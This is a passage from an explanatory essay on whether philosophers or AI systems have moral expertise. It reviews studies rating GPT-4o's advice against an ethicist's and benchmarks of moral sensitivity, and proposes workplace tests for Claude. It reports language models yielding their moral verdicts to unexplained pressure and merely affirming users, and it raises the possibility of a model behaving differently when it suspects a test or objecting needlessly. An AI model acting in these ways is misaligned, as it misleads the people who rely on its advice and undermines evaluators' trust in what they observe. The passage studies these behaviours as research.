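For the same reason, two groups can be equally susceptible to framing without being equally reliable. Suppose the right answer to some question is yes, and that 70 or 90 per cent of philosophers say yes, depending on the order of presentation, while 10 or 30 per cent of the public do. Both groups shift by 20 points, but on average 80 per cent of the philosophers are right, compared with 20 per cent of the public. Some defenders of philosophers now argue along these lines that philosophers' judgments may be better informed even if they are no less open to bias. So the experiments don't refute Singer's claim that philosophers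 are right more often than other people, but they do weaken one reason for believing it, which is that training should give some protection against bias.

### Looking for an independent check

Hard moral cases, such as the ventilator case, lack the definite outcomes that, as Schmittat and Burgmer note, let people check an expert in chess, chemistry or mathematics.

Moral questions may still have right answers. *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts* argues that moral expertise requires only that people can be mistaken about morality and that some moral claims are sounder than others. But a person could have such expertise without anyone being able to confirm it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) finds the same obstacle to building an AI system that imitates expert moral thinking, since there is no agreed benchmark to train or test it against.

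Researchers can still check for things that ought to go with good judgment, such as good conduct. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) summarises a series of studies in which professional ethicists behaved no better on average than other professors. But people with good judgment don't always live by it, so this is only weak evidence about ethicists' verdicts. Kilov and colleagues have also compared philosophers with laypeople on whether they notice what matters in a case.

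Easy cases offer a different way to check an adviser's moral judgment. A hospital can reasonably reject an adviser who thinks doctors may experiment on patients without telling them, since nearly everyone would accept this as a test. But most candidates will pass, so the test can't show which of them has the best judgment. It also doesn't help with cases on which decent people disagree.

Many verdicts also depend on factual predictions that can be checked. The guest on the radio may oppose kidney sales because he expects sellers to regret them. Researchers could follow people who have sold a kidney and ask whether they regret it. An ethics consultant may recommend what she thinks an unconscious patient would have wanted. Sometimes the patient wakes up, and she can find out whether she was right. Over several years this would give her a record that a hospital could compare with the records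 of doctors and relatives. The record would show how well she judges what patients want, but not whether she gives their wishes the right weight.

History might provide a longer record of philosophers' moral judgments. Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that the law should not punish sex between men, and many people now agree with him, though most of his contemporaries did not. But Aristotle defended slavery, and anyone who remembers only Bentham will overrate philosophers. A fair count would have to include forgotten philosophers and compare them with the lawyers, clergy and farmers of their time, few of whom left their opinions in writing. Surveys have now begun to record many philosophers' views on eating meat, genetic engineering and capital punishment. In a century, people will be able to compare those views with the public's from the same years and see whose have lasted,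 though they will judge them by their own moral views, which may also be mistaken.

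## What it shows when people prefer an AI's moral advice to an ethicist's

Hard moral questions have no answer key, so some researchers have asked ordinary people to read moral advice from different sources and say which is better. Several of these studies compare human advice with advice from large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Raters have often preferred the AI's advice, and some people have taken this as evidence that AI systems are moral experts.

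### GPT-4o against a newspaper ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT models first with ordinary Americans and then with an expert ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults in the first study rated explanations of moral judgments written by either GPT-3.5-turbo or other participants. The raters found the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its judgments more often, but the differences were small.

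Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. In the second study, 900 people rated his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas from the column, without being told that an AI had written any of it. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

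Dillion and colleagues describe this as passing a comparative moral Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges think its moral answers are at least as good as a person's. The result therefore depends entirely on the judges. In an ordinary Turing test, a machine passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. GPT-4o might well have failed that test, since raters who had to guess often recognised the AI's text.

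The second study tested only one ethicist, Appiah, who had written his answers for newspaper readers and not for a contest. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) also point out that the columns' dates overlapped with the period covered by GPT-4o's training data, so the model may have been trained on some of Appiah's answers.

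### What the word "perceived" concedes

Dillion and colleagues first released the paper as a preprint called *Large Language Models as Moral Experts? GPT-4o Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance*. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes the preprint's claim that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". In the published title, the model only "rivals" the ethicist, and only in "perceived" moral expertise. The published abstract suggests that people may come to see these models as sources of moral expertise, which could happen even if the models had none.

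Perceived moral expertise is how moral, trustworthy or correct raters find a piece of advice, not whether the advice is correct. A rater who marks Appiah's answer as incorrect is reporting that it seems wrong to her, and she could be right or mistaken.

The ratings don't measure expertise in ethical theory either. Nobody asked GPT-4o or Appiah to explain what Kant's ethics implies about a reader's problem, and most of the raters could not have graded such an explanation. GPT-4o may know a lot of moral theory, but showing that would take other tests. The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff told Scientific American that language models have a "superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations" because they learn from far more text than any person can read. He is inferring that the models know what is right because they know what people have written about ethics, as a radio listener does when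 he defers to a professor.

Ratings can even favour the worse adviser. Suppose two advisers answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and the majority of readers gives the right answer to seven of them. The first adviser always sides with the majority, so she is right seven times. The second is right nine times, so she must disagree with the majority at least twice. Readers will probably give the second adviser lower marks because they disagree with her more often.

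Agreement with an adviser seems to affect people's ratings a great deal. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, had about a thousand people in Britain judge a dilemma before reading an adviser's recommendation. One dilemma was whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding. Participants trusted an adviser much more when its recommendation matched their own judgment.

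In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used more ordinary problems. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favour of keeping the promise and four in favour of taking the extra money. Across six such problems, people who read the unselfish advice rated its quality 79 out of 100 on average, while people who read the selfish advice rated it 39. The unselfish advice may have been better, but anyone who used these scores to measure the adviser's expertise would get two very different results for the same model.

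### Style

Much of the AI's advantage may come from how it writes. An earlier study, *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-4 with undergraduates. The researchers asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong, and chose the best answer for each act. GPT-4 answered the same questions in up to 600 characters. Then 286 American adults compared the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a computer had written half of them.

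The participants thought that GPT-4's answers were more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy, and that they came from a more virtuous person. The overall effect was large. The typical participant chose GPT-4's answer as the more intelligent three more times than the student's, but as the more virtuous only one more time. The answers did not clearly differ in how compassionate, emotional or biased they seemed. Aharoni and colleagues note that psychopaths, who are said to "know the words but not the music", can also tell moral rules from conventions.

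One of the acts was a robbery at gunpoint by a man who wanted money for drugs. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, whether or not he pulled the trigger, and had taken a hard-working person's money to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy and was perpetuating a cycle of addiction and harm. GPT-4's answer sounds more like an ethics textbook, but both answers condemn the robbery, so a preference for one can't show that its writer is better at judging whether an act is wrong.

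A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the AI's advantage to style. This is plausible, since GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer on average. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead. But style is hard to separate from content because, as Aharoni and colleagues point out, readers infer what a writer means partly from the choice of words. A clearly explained reason also gives the reader more to think about than a muddled one.

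Meincke and colleagues tried to reduce the difference in style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. They used only dilemmas the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release. Their raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with experience in ethics. When the raters judged one piece of advice at a time, they found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's. When they chose between the two, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time.

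So GPT-4 did at least as well as Appiah even when it imitated him, although one example is unlikely to have removed every difference in style. Meincke and colleagues conclude that AI can give ethical advice "of expert quality". But they measured quality by how useful people found the advice, and a man who hopes to be told he may break his promise to his uncle could find bad advice very useful.

### How the label changes the rating

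People who prefer an AI's advice when they don't know its source may still not want an AI adviser. Meincke and colleagues showed this in a second experiment with 642 people. One group read only the dilemmas and, when asked whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, chose the AI 27 per cent of the time. A second group read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, and judged the AI's more useful 47 per cent of the time. A third group, which differed from the second only in not seeing the labels, did so 54 per cent of the time. The first group answered a differently worded question, so part of the difference between 27 and 47 per cent may be due to the wording.

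Myers and Everett found the same distrust when they gave people identical advice and told them it came from either a trained human or an AI. People trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it in future, and would blame someone more for following it. Even among people who agreed with the advice, those who were told it came from an AI expected to disagree with their adviser more often in future, as if the AI had given good advice by chance.

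People's beliefs about who wrote a piece of advice can also affect how they judge it, even when those beliefs are wrong. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed an AI had written, whether or not it had. On the most troubling dilemmas, people agreed more with the AI's answers than with those of other people, but they tended to think the answers they agreed with were human. Professional training may not prevent this effect. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinicians rated psychological advice from a Swedish newspaper and from GPT-4. They could not tell which was which, but they gave higher ratings to the advice they thought an expert had written.

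A reader who can't check a moral argument herself may reasonably care who is making it, as she would with a diagnosis. But her rating of the advice then partly reflects what she already thought about AI systems and experts, so it is weak evidence about either.

### Advice that persuades without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether people follow an AI's moral advice only when it gives them good reasons. They used the footbridge problem, in which pushing a man off a bridge would save five people, and two answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022 to questions that differed only in wording. One answer favoured sacrificing one person to save five, and the other opposed it. The 1,269 participants read one of the answers, with or without its supporting argument, and learned that it came from either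 ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The table shows how many then thought it right to push the man.

| Source of the advice | Supporting argument | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice made a large difference, but neither the argument nor the source made a significant one. If there is one right answer, even the smallest gap in the table means that, on average, more than a fifth of the people in those two groups were wrong, by the same calculation as for philosophers and question order.

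Participants also rated the plausibility of the advice and the moral authority of the adviser. Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT gave the adviser less authority but found the same words more plausible. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people wanted a way out of a painful choice, took whatever advice they got, and then looked for a way to justify taking it. If so, some people find advice plausible because they have followed it. The experiment can't establish this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that people followed the advice because they rated it highly.

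Landes and colleagues found something similar in everyday cases like the laptop. An AI that recommended taking the extra money was no more persuasive when it gave sensible reasons than when it merely restated the problem. But people moved towards keeping the promise when the AI gave an absurd reason, warning that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if their owners sell them too cheaply. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough, and defer to it if it does.

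In another of their experiments, people first asked the AI for help with problems of their own. It gave some of them deliberately useless answers, such as advice to try daily interpretive dance and potted plants when teammates weren't doing their share. These people trusted it less, but its later moral advice swayed them about as much as people who had received sensible answers. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to shift their judgments towards the AI's advice. Someone who says she doesn't trust an AI's moral advice may therefore be more influenced by it than she thinks.

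### The case for taking ratings seriously

Raters may sometimes prefer a piece of advice because it is better. People can recognise a good reason that they would not have thought of, which is why Mintz-Woo expects philosophers' arguments to help the public. The experiment with the sentient laptop gives this some support. People rated the AI's advice highest when it gave sensible reasons, lower when it gave none, and lowest when it gave absurd ones. But advice with sensible reasons persuaded them no more than advice without reasons, so their ratings reflected the quality of the reasons better than their changes of mind did.

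If ordinary people are usually right, agreeing with them is also some evidence that an adviser is right. In the ten-question example, an adviser who sided with the majority only twice could be right at most five times. Low ratings might therefore help identify a terrible adviser, even if high ratings can't pick out the best one. Ratings would be least useful on the questions most people get wrong, and those are the questions where an expert could help most.

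The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it was "wrongheaded" to trust the average judgment of hurried online raters over Appiah's, because Appiah had thought long and earnestly about his answers. Marcus is right that a hurried reader may miss the point of an unwelcome answer. But his objection partly depends on Singer's claim that long and careful thought makes a philosopher's moral judgments more reliable, and the evidence for that claim is indirect.

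People often have only ratings to go on when they judge human advisers, too. The staff at the Gemelli hospital in Rome were pleased with their ethics consultants, but nobody could check whether the consultants' advice was correct. Appiah's academic work is good evidence that he knows moral theory, but someone who trusts his verdicts only because readers find them wise has no good reason to dismiss the same evidence when it favours GPT-4o. She could trust both advisers a little more because of their ratings, or decide that ratings are poor evidence for either. The second seems wiser, because ratings vary so much with whether raters agree with the advice and how it is labelled.

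Raters who know ethics would be more likely than the general public to notice a bad argument or a neglected consideration. Of the 17 experts who took part in Meincke and colleagues' study, 11 chose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's, and they preferred GPT-4's about 56 per cent of the time. This is more impressive than the same figure from the general public would be, but with so few participants, experts in general could easily prefer Appiah's. Ethicists also disagree about hard cases, so even a large panel's approval would not show that the advice was right.

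### Faults that raters can't see, and newer models

A rater who reads one answer can't tell whether the adviser would have said the opposite if asked a little differently. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' moral judgments could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which four models, including GPT-4o, favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more than a sample of Americans did. Someone who read a single well-written argument for doing nothing couldn't detect this tendency. Human ethicists also have biases that a reader of one column would miss, as the experiments on question order showed.

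The studies that compared AI advice with human advice all used models that are now out of date. Even those published in 2026 used GPT-4, GPT-4o or versions of GPT-3.5, and newer models are far more capable. Their moral leanings may also differ. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, and Myers and Everett's participants tended to distrust utilitarian advisers, even after allowing for whether participants agreed with the advice. People might therefore like a newer model's advice more because it is better written, or less because it more often recommends sacrificing one person to save several.

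Repeating the contest between Appiah and GPT-4o with a current model would show whether the public's preference has changed. The results would be more informative if the new study included several ethicists who disagree with one another, put each case to every adviser in more than one wording, and asked raters to record their own verdicts before reading any advice. Researchers could then separate consistency from eloquence and see how often a rater gave high marks to an adviser who disagreed with her. They would still need a different kind of test to find out whether a model gives its advice because of the considerations that support it.

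## Whether AI systems that know ethical theory notice what matters in a case

Suppose a doctor asks an AI system whether to tell a patient that her cancer has returned. The system advises him to tell her, because people have a right to make decisions about their own lives. It may have given this advice for that reason, or only because most writing about doctors and bad news favours honesty. One way to find out is to change the case so that the patient has asked not to hear any more results. If the system gives the same advice with the same explanation, it was probably not responding to her right to decide.

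### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that a system can perform well without understanding. He was responding to claims that AI models have moral expertise, which rest partly on the public's preference for their advice. He said the phrase "moral expertise" "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for". May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones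 might be.

The paper describes three obstacles to testing for competence. One is that a model may be repeating its training text, which includes the well-known moral test questions and people's comments on them. The researchers therefore want new questions designed to catch a model that is guessing what people want to hear. They also want testers to vary the wording and format. In one case, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to write a short reply or choose from a list.

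Another obstacle is that many things can affect whether an act is wrong. Lying to one's husband is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects his surprise party. Whether one tells it on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A good test would change details of both kinds and check that only the relevant ones affect the answer. The remaining obstacle is that moral norms differ between cultures and between areas of life. The researchers don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take an international effort.

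Competence is different from both theory expertise and verdict expertise. An AI system can know every published argument about lying and still fail to notice that the email it is drafting is a lie. Julie, who does the kind thing but can't explain why, is competent without knowing any theory, provided that the other person's need moves her. A competent adviser may lack verdict expertise because she weighs the right considerations badly or is no more reliable than anyone else. A man who always does what a wise friend tells him could have reliable verdicts without being competent. Gesang's stricter test for moral experts requires both reliability and something like competence.

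Haas and colleagues nonetheless think that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably when very many people use it. Nobody can check all of its verdicts, and on hard questions nobody has an independent way to check even one. A model that bases its good advice on the considerations that support that advice has some chance of advising well in situations unlike any it has met, while one that relies on a case's resemblance to familiar ones may go wrong when the resemblance is misleading. This difference matters a great deal if a hospital wants the model to help decide who gets an organ transplant.

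### Cases that someone has already sorted

Nobody can respond to a consideration without noticing it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* counts sorting the relevant information in a situation as part of moral expertise, and several philosophers use the term "moral sensitivity" for the ability to notice which features of an unsorted situation matter morally. Most tests of AI systems require little moral sensitivity. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' ethical abilities. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer, such as the opinions of people recruited online. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. The reviewers found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the morally relevant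 details.

One of these tests might present the ventilator case like this: "A woman is permanently unconscious. Her daughter says she would have refused life support, but her son objects. Should the doctors withdraw it?" Whoever wrote that question has already done much of the ethics consultant's work by picking out the relevant facts. The consultant started with a phone call and a long medical record, and had to find out for herself why the son distrusted the prognosis.

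Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to find out how much this sorting helps AI systems. For each case, they asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to list the morally relevant features, give them weights that added up to 100, explain why each feature mattered, reach an overall judgment, and say what further information would help.

The first experiment used 12 cases from earlier studies. Laypeople recruited online did the same five tasks as the models, and 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five.

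For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection, so the stories could not have been in the models' training data. They had GPT-4o rewrite the stories without morally loaded language, and an independent expert in moral philosophy chose the best 12. For example, "he betrayed his friend's confidence" might become "he mentioned his friend's test results over dinner", placed among details about what everyone ordered and who paid. Twelve academic philosophers who specialised in ethics also took part, and 586 new raters compared the answers.

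The table shows the expected percentage of comparisons in which a rater would say that an adviser identified the relevant features better than the laypeople did. The percentages are converted from the study's own estimates, and 50 per cent would be an even match.

| Adviser | Published cases | New cases without cue words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
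| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Philosophers | Did not take part | No clear difference |

On the new cases, three of the six models did worse than the laypeople at finding the features that mattered, and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighing those features. But no model was clearly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than the laypeople at identifying what further information was needed. The gaps were modest, since even Claude would win about two in five comparisons with the laypeople.

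The philosophers did no better than the laypeople on any of the five tasks, though the researchers had expected them to. This is some evidence against the idea that training in ethics helps people see what matters in a situation. It would be stronger if the raters had been better placed to judge, but they were laypeople too, and a rater who overlooks a feature may not give an adviser credit for noticing it. A philosopher who noticed something subtle about the dinner might have seemed to be dwelling on something trivial. Nearly three-quarters of raters typically agreed on which answer was better, but they may all have missed the same thing or liked the same style.

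For each case, the researchers also hand-picked the lay answer with the fullest and most persuasive reasons, from a pool of four to six in the first experiment. They chose the best of three philosophers' answers in a similar way, but used each model's first answer. The models that fell behind were therefore being compared with good lay answers, and might have matched typical ones. The philosophers' result is also harder to interpret, because choosing from about five lay answers but only three philosophers' answers gave the lay answers an advantage.

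The researchers chose the lay answers by hand in both experiments, so this selection can't explain why the models did worse in the second. The missing cue words may not be the whole explanation either, because the published cases, or discussions of them, may have been in the models' training data. The raters also differed, with most of the first group living in North America and most of the second in Britain. A cleaner experiment would show the same raters two versions of each new story, one with the moral vocabulary and one without it.

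### Grading the reasoning

Philosophers could instead decide in advance what a good answer should contain. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases. In one case, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. A second expert reviewed each case's criteria, which are weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). An AI model scored the responses. A response that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100.

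The researchers mainly marked models' "thinking traces", the text a model produces while working towards its final answer. On average, 14 models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 53 per cent of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48 per cent of those about fitting the considerations together logically. In a case about using AI in mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients. The scores may be inaccurate, because companies often release only a summary of a model's thinking, which can leave things out.

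These criteria partly measure moral sensitivity, but they mostly measure skill in analysing a moral problem, which belongs to theory expertise. They do not measure verdict expertise. To check that the criteria were fair, two groups of experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 cases, and the two sets scored about the same. This fits the researchers' view that such dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions. But if the dilemmas have right answers, a model could score highly while reaching the wrong conclusion in every case.

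A separate set of 150 cases tests expertise in theory more directly by asking models to reason within a named theory. The models averaged 66 per cent on Kant's ethics, 65 per cent on Bentham's utilitarianism, 58 per cent on Aristotle's virtue ethics, and 57 per cent on David Gauthier's theory that morality is a bargain between self-interested people. A hospital ethicist who has to work with many outlooks would need to perform more evenly across theories.

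In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the main benchmark makes models look worse than they are. The philosophers were asked to list every important point, but someone who writes an essay about a dilemma seldom mentions them all. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to make the same kind of list. On a sample of 100 cases, lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 84 and 89 per cent of what the philosophers had listed. The same models' ordinary answers had scored between 68 and 72.

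This is a fair comparison, and it suggests that models know much more than they mention. But lists by four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent, although their ordinary answers had scored below 60. Even weak models may know nearly everything that matters in these cases, or any long list of sensible points may match most of what a philosopher writes, at least when another AI model does the marking.

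Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar also found 5,748 points that only the models had made and 2,542 that only the philosophers had made. Nearly half of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma evenly or suggesting concrete steps. These are useful in an answer, but a writer can include them without noticing anything specific to the case. The two sides were about level on consequences, harms and benefits. The philosophers more often mentioned effects on someone's career, on institutions and on relationships, while the models more often mentioned deception and dignity.

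The wording of the philosophers' criteria may also have lowered the scores. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 look for criteria that broke the benchmark's rule against requiring one line of argument. It rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the changes, and the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89. Some of the original criteria probably were unfair, for example because they combined two requirements in one criterion. But the new criteria hardly separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89, and GPT-5.4 scored 90.

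The experts who helped test *MoReBench* also wrote deliberately poor and mediocre answers, which scored lower than the good ones under the original criteria. Marking the same answers with the new criteria would show whether the rewriting removed unfair demands or just lowered the standard. If the poor answers now score nearly as well as the good ones, the models' higher scores mean little.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* appeals to ordinary experience. It invites readers to give a leading model any moral problem they like, and predicts that the answer will almost certainly be more sophisticated and sensible than most people's. This is probably true, but it doesn't show whether the model would notice a moral problem on its own, because the reader has already noticed it.

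### Newer models among distractions

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on *Discerning What Matters*, have since tested newer models on messier material, with better results. For *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, they had GPT-5.4 write more than four thousand short cases, selected 1,000, and added distractions to them. Some versions opened with an unrelated, often emotional story. Others had irrelevant details in the case itself, or followed someone's earlier conversation with a chatbot about something else. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features with and without the distractions.

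This method needs no human raters because it compares each model only with itself. Adding a morally irrelevant detail to a case shouldn't change the features a model lists. The researchers used software to measure how similar in meaning two lists were, with a maximum score of 1. Lists made with and without the irrelevant details averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for two unrelated cases typically scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The details often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. When the researchers tested a tiny older model as a check, several kinds of irrelevant detail lowered its scores to about the level of unrelated cases.

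So the newer models are not easily distracted, but this doesn't show they have overcome the weakness in the earlier experiment. That experiment removed the moral vocabulary from its cases, while this one favored cases with the clearest moral vocabulary. A model might notice a betrayal amid any amount of irrelevant detail when the word "betrayal" is in the text, and still miss it when the text contains only what the man said at dinner.

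As Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, a model's answers can be stable without being accurate. The similarity score could also stay high if a distraction made a model drop one crucial feature from a list of ten, because the other nine would still match.

The distracting stories came from a study by Shaw and colleagues. Zhu and Lazar report that the study found irrelevant emotional material could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. The two results are compatible, because a model may list the same features of a case and still change its verdict.

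### Reasons and pressure

If models can recite the right considerations without being guided by them, their explanations are weak evidence of competence. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for signs of this in 13 models. They applied the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The models answered six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and Kohlberg's case of a man who could steal a drug to save his wife. AI judges placed 86 per cent of the answers in the top two stages, which only about 20 per cent of adults reach. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners.

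Giving high-stage reasons doesn't by itself show that a model isn't thinking about the dilemmas. A professor of ethics would probably appeal to principles in all six too, and nobody would conclude that she wasn't thinking about them. A mismatch between a model's reasons and its choices would be better evidence. The two broadly agreed in most models, but a few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained for reasoning. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can steal the drug in the Heinz dilemma, or refuse to, for reasons at any stage, so it isn't clear that a choice itself has a stage.

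A competent adviser should also change her mind because of reasons, not merely because someone objects. Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested this in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. They asked nine models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, factual and moral questions with two possible answers. They then repeated the questions, adding that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without saying why. On factual questions, the models corrected 40 per cent of their wrong answers when the hint was right and gave up 32 per cent of their right answers when it was wrong. On moral questions, both figures were 37 per cent.

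Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good pressure from bad on moral questions, but their result may show only that these models did not know, or did not accept, the benchmark's answers to questions in this format. By their own figures, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50 per cent of the time before any hints, the rate expected from tossing a coin. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, it has no reason to treat a "helpful" hint differently from a "misleading" one, and it will give way to both equally often.

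The amount of switching is still worrying, because an adviser who changes more than a third of her moral verdicts after an unexplained appeal to experts or the majority is not relying much on the features of the case. But the models differed widely. GPT-4o changed its verdict about one time in seven, and the smaller GPT-4o mini about two times in three. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out the further danger that a system that mostly affirms people's own ideas won't give them the resistance they need to develop critical judgment.

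### Testing an AI system on a hospital case

An AI system might have expertise in medical ethics even if it had no general expertise in ethics. The smallest test in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues used eight medical ethics cases and took experts' judgments as the standard. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used a questionnaire by the psychologist Georg Lind that measures how consistently someone reasons about moral problems. It presents a doctor's dilemma and a dilemma about two workers, with 12 statements about each. Consistency is different from competence as Haas and colleagues define it, and a system could be entirely consistent about the doctor's dilemma without knowing who may decide for an unconscious patient.

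A better test would give the system the same material a consultant has. In the ventilator case, this would include the medical record, the hospital's policies, the nurses' notes and a transcript of the family meeting, along with many irrelevant details about parking and visiting hours. The system would have to notice that the mother was being treated for a cancer she expected to survive when she said she would fight to the end. It would also have to ask how much more certain the neurologist would be in ten days. The testers could then change one fact, so that she made the remark after her doctors told her she might never wake from an operation. The system should now give more weight to her son's account of her wishes. As a control, the testers could change her room number, which should make no difference to the system's answer.

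Experienced consultants, and doctors with no training in ethics, could work through the same files as the AI system. A panel that didn't know who had written which answer would count what each had found, missed or wrongly treated as important. Consultants who disagree about whether to withdraw the ventilator can often agree that the circumstances of the mother's remark matter, so the panel could score these findings with some confidence. If the AI system found more than the consultants did, that would be good evidence of moral sensitivity within medicine. The same method could not establish that the system's verdicts were better than the consultants'.

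### Ethical practice before ethical theory

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model Claude, describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. In it, the company says it cares more about whether Claude knows how to act well in a particular situation than about how well it can theorise about ethics, and observes that plenty of people with little interest in moral theory are wise about real moral problems.

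Anthropic's statement of what it wants Claude to be like is not evidence that Claude is like that. An excellent essay on Kant wouldn't be evidence either, and good answers to dilemmas labelled as dilemmas would be some evidence, but not enough. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish understanding moral reasons from shaping one's behaviour by them, and think that current models are far better at the first. Kilov and colleagues, in their study of distractions, warn that reasoning well about written cases doesn't establish competence in practice.

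Better evidence would come from watching Claude do ordinary work. Suppose a hospital asks it to shorten a waiting list by removing everyone who has missed two appointments. The records show that most of these patients don't speak English and that the hospital sent reminders only in English. Claude should notice this and raise it before removing anyone, even though nobody has mentioned ethics. If the hospital had sent the reminders in the patients' own languages, Claude should not raise this objection. Its response in each case should be the same if a manager adds that experts have approved the plan, and when Claude has no reason to suspect a test.

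Testers would need many pairs of tasks like these, from many kinds of work. They would have to count needless objections as well as missed problems, because a system that objected to everything would never miss a problem. Before anyone called Claude an expert, the testers would also have to give the same waiting list to the clerks who usually manage it, some of whom would have noticed the reminders too.
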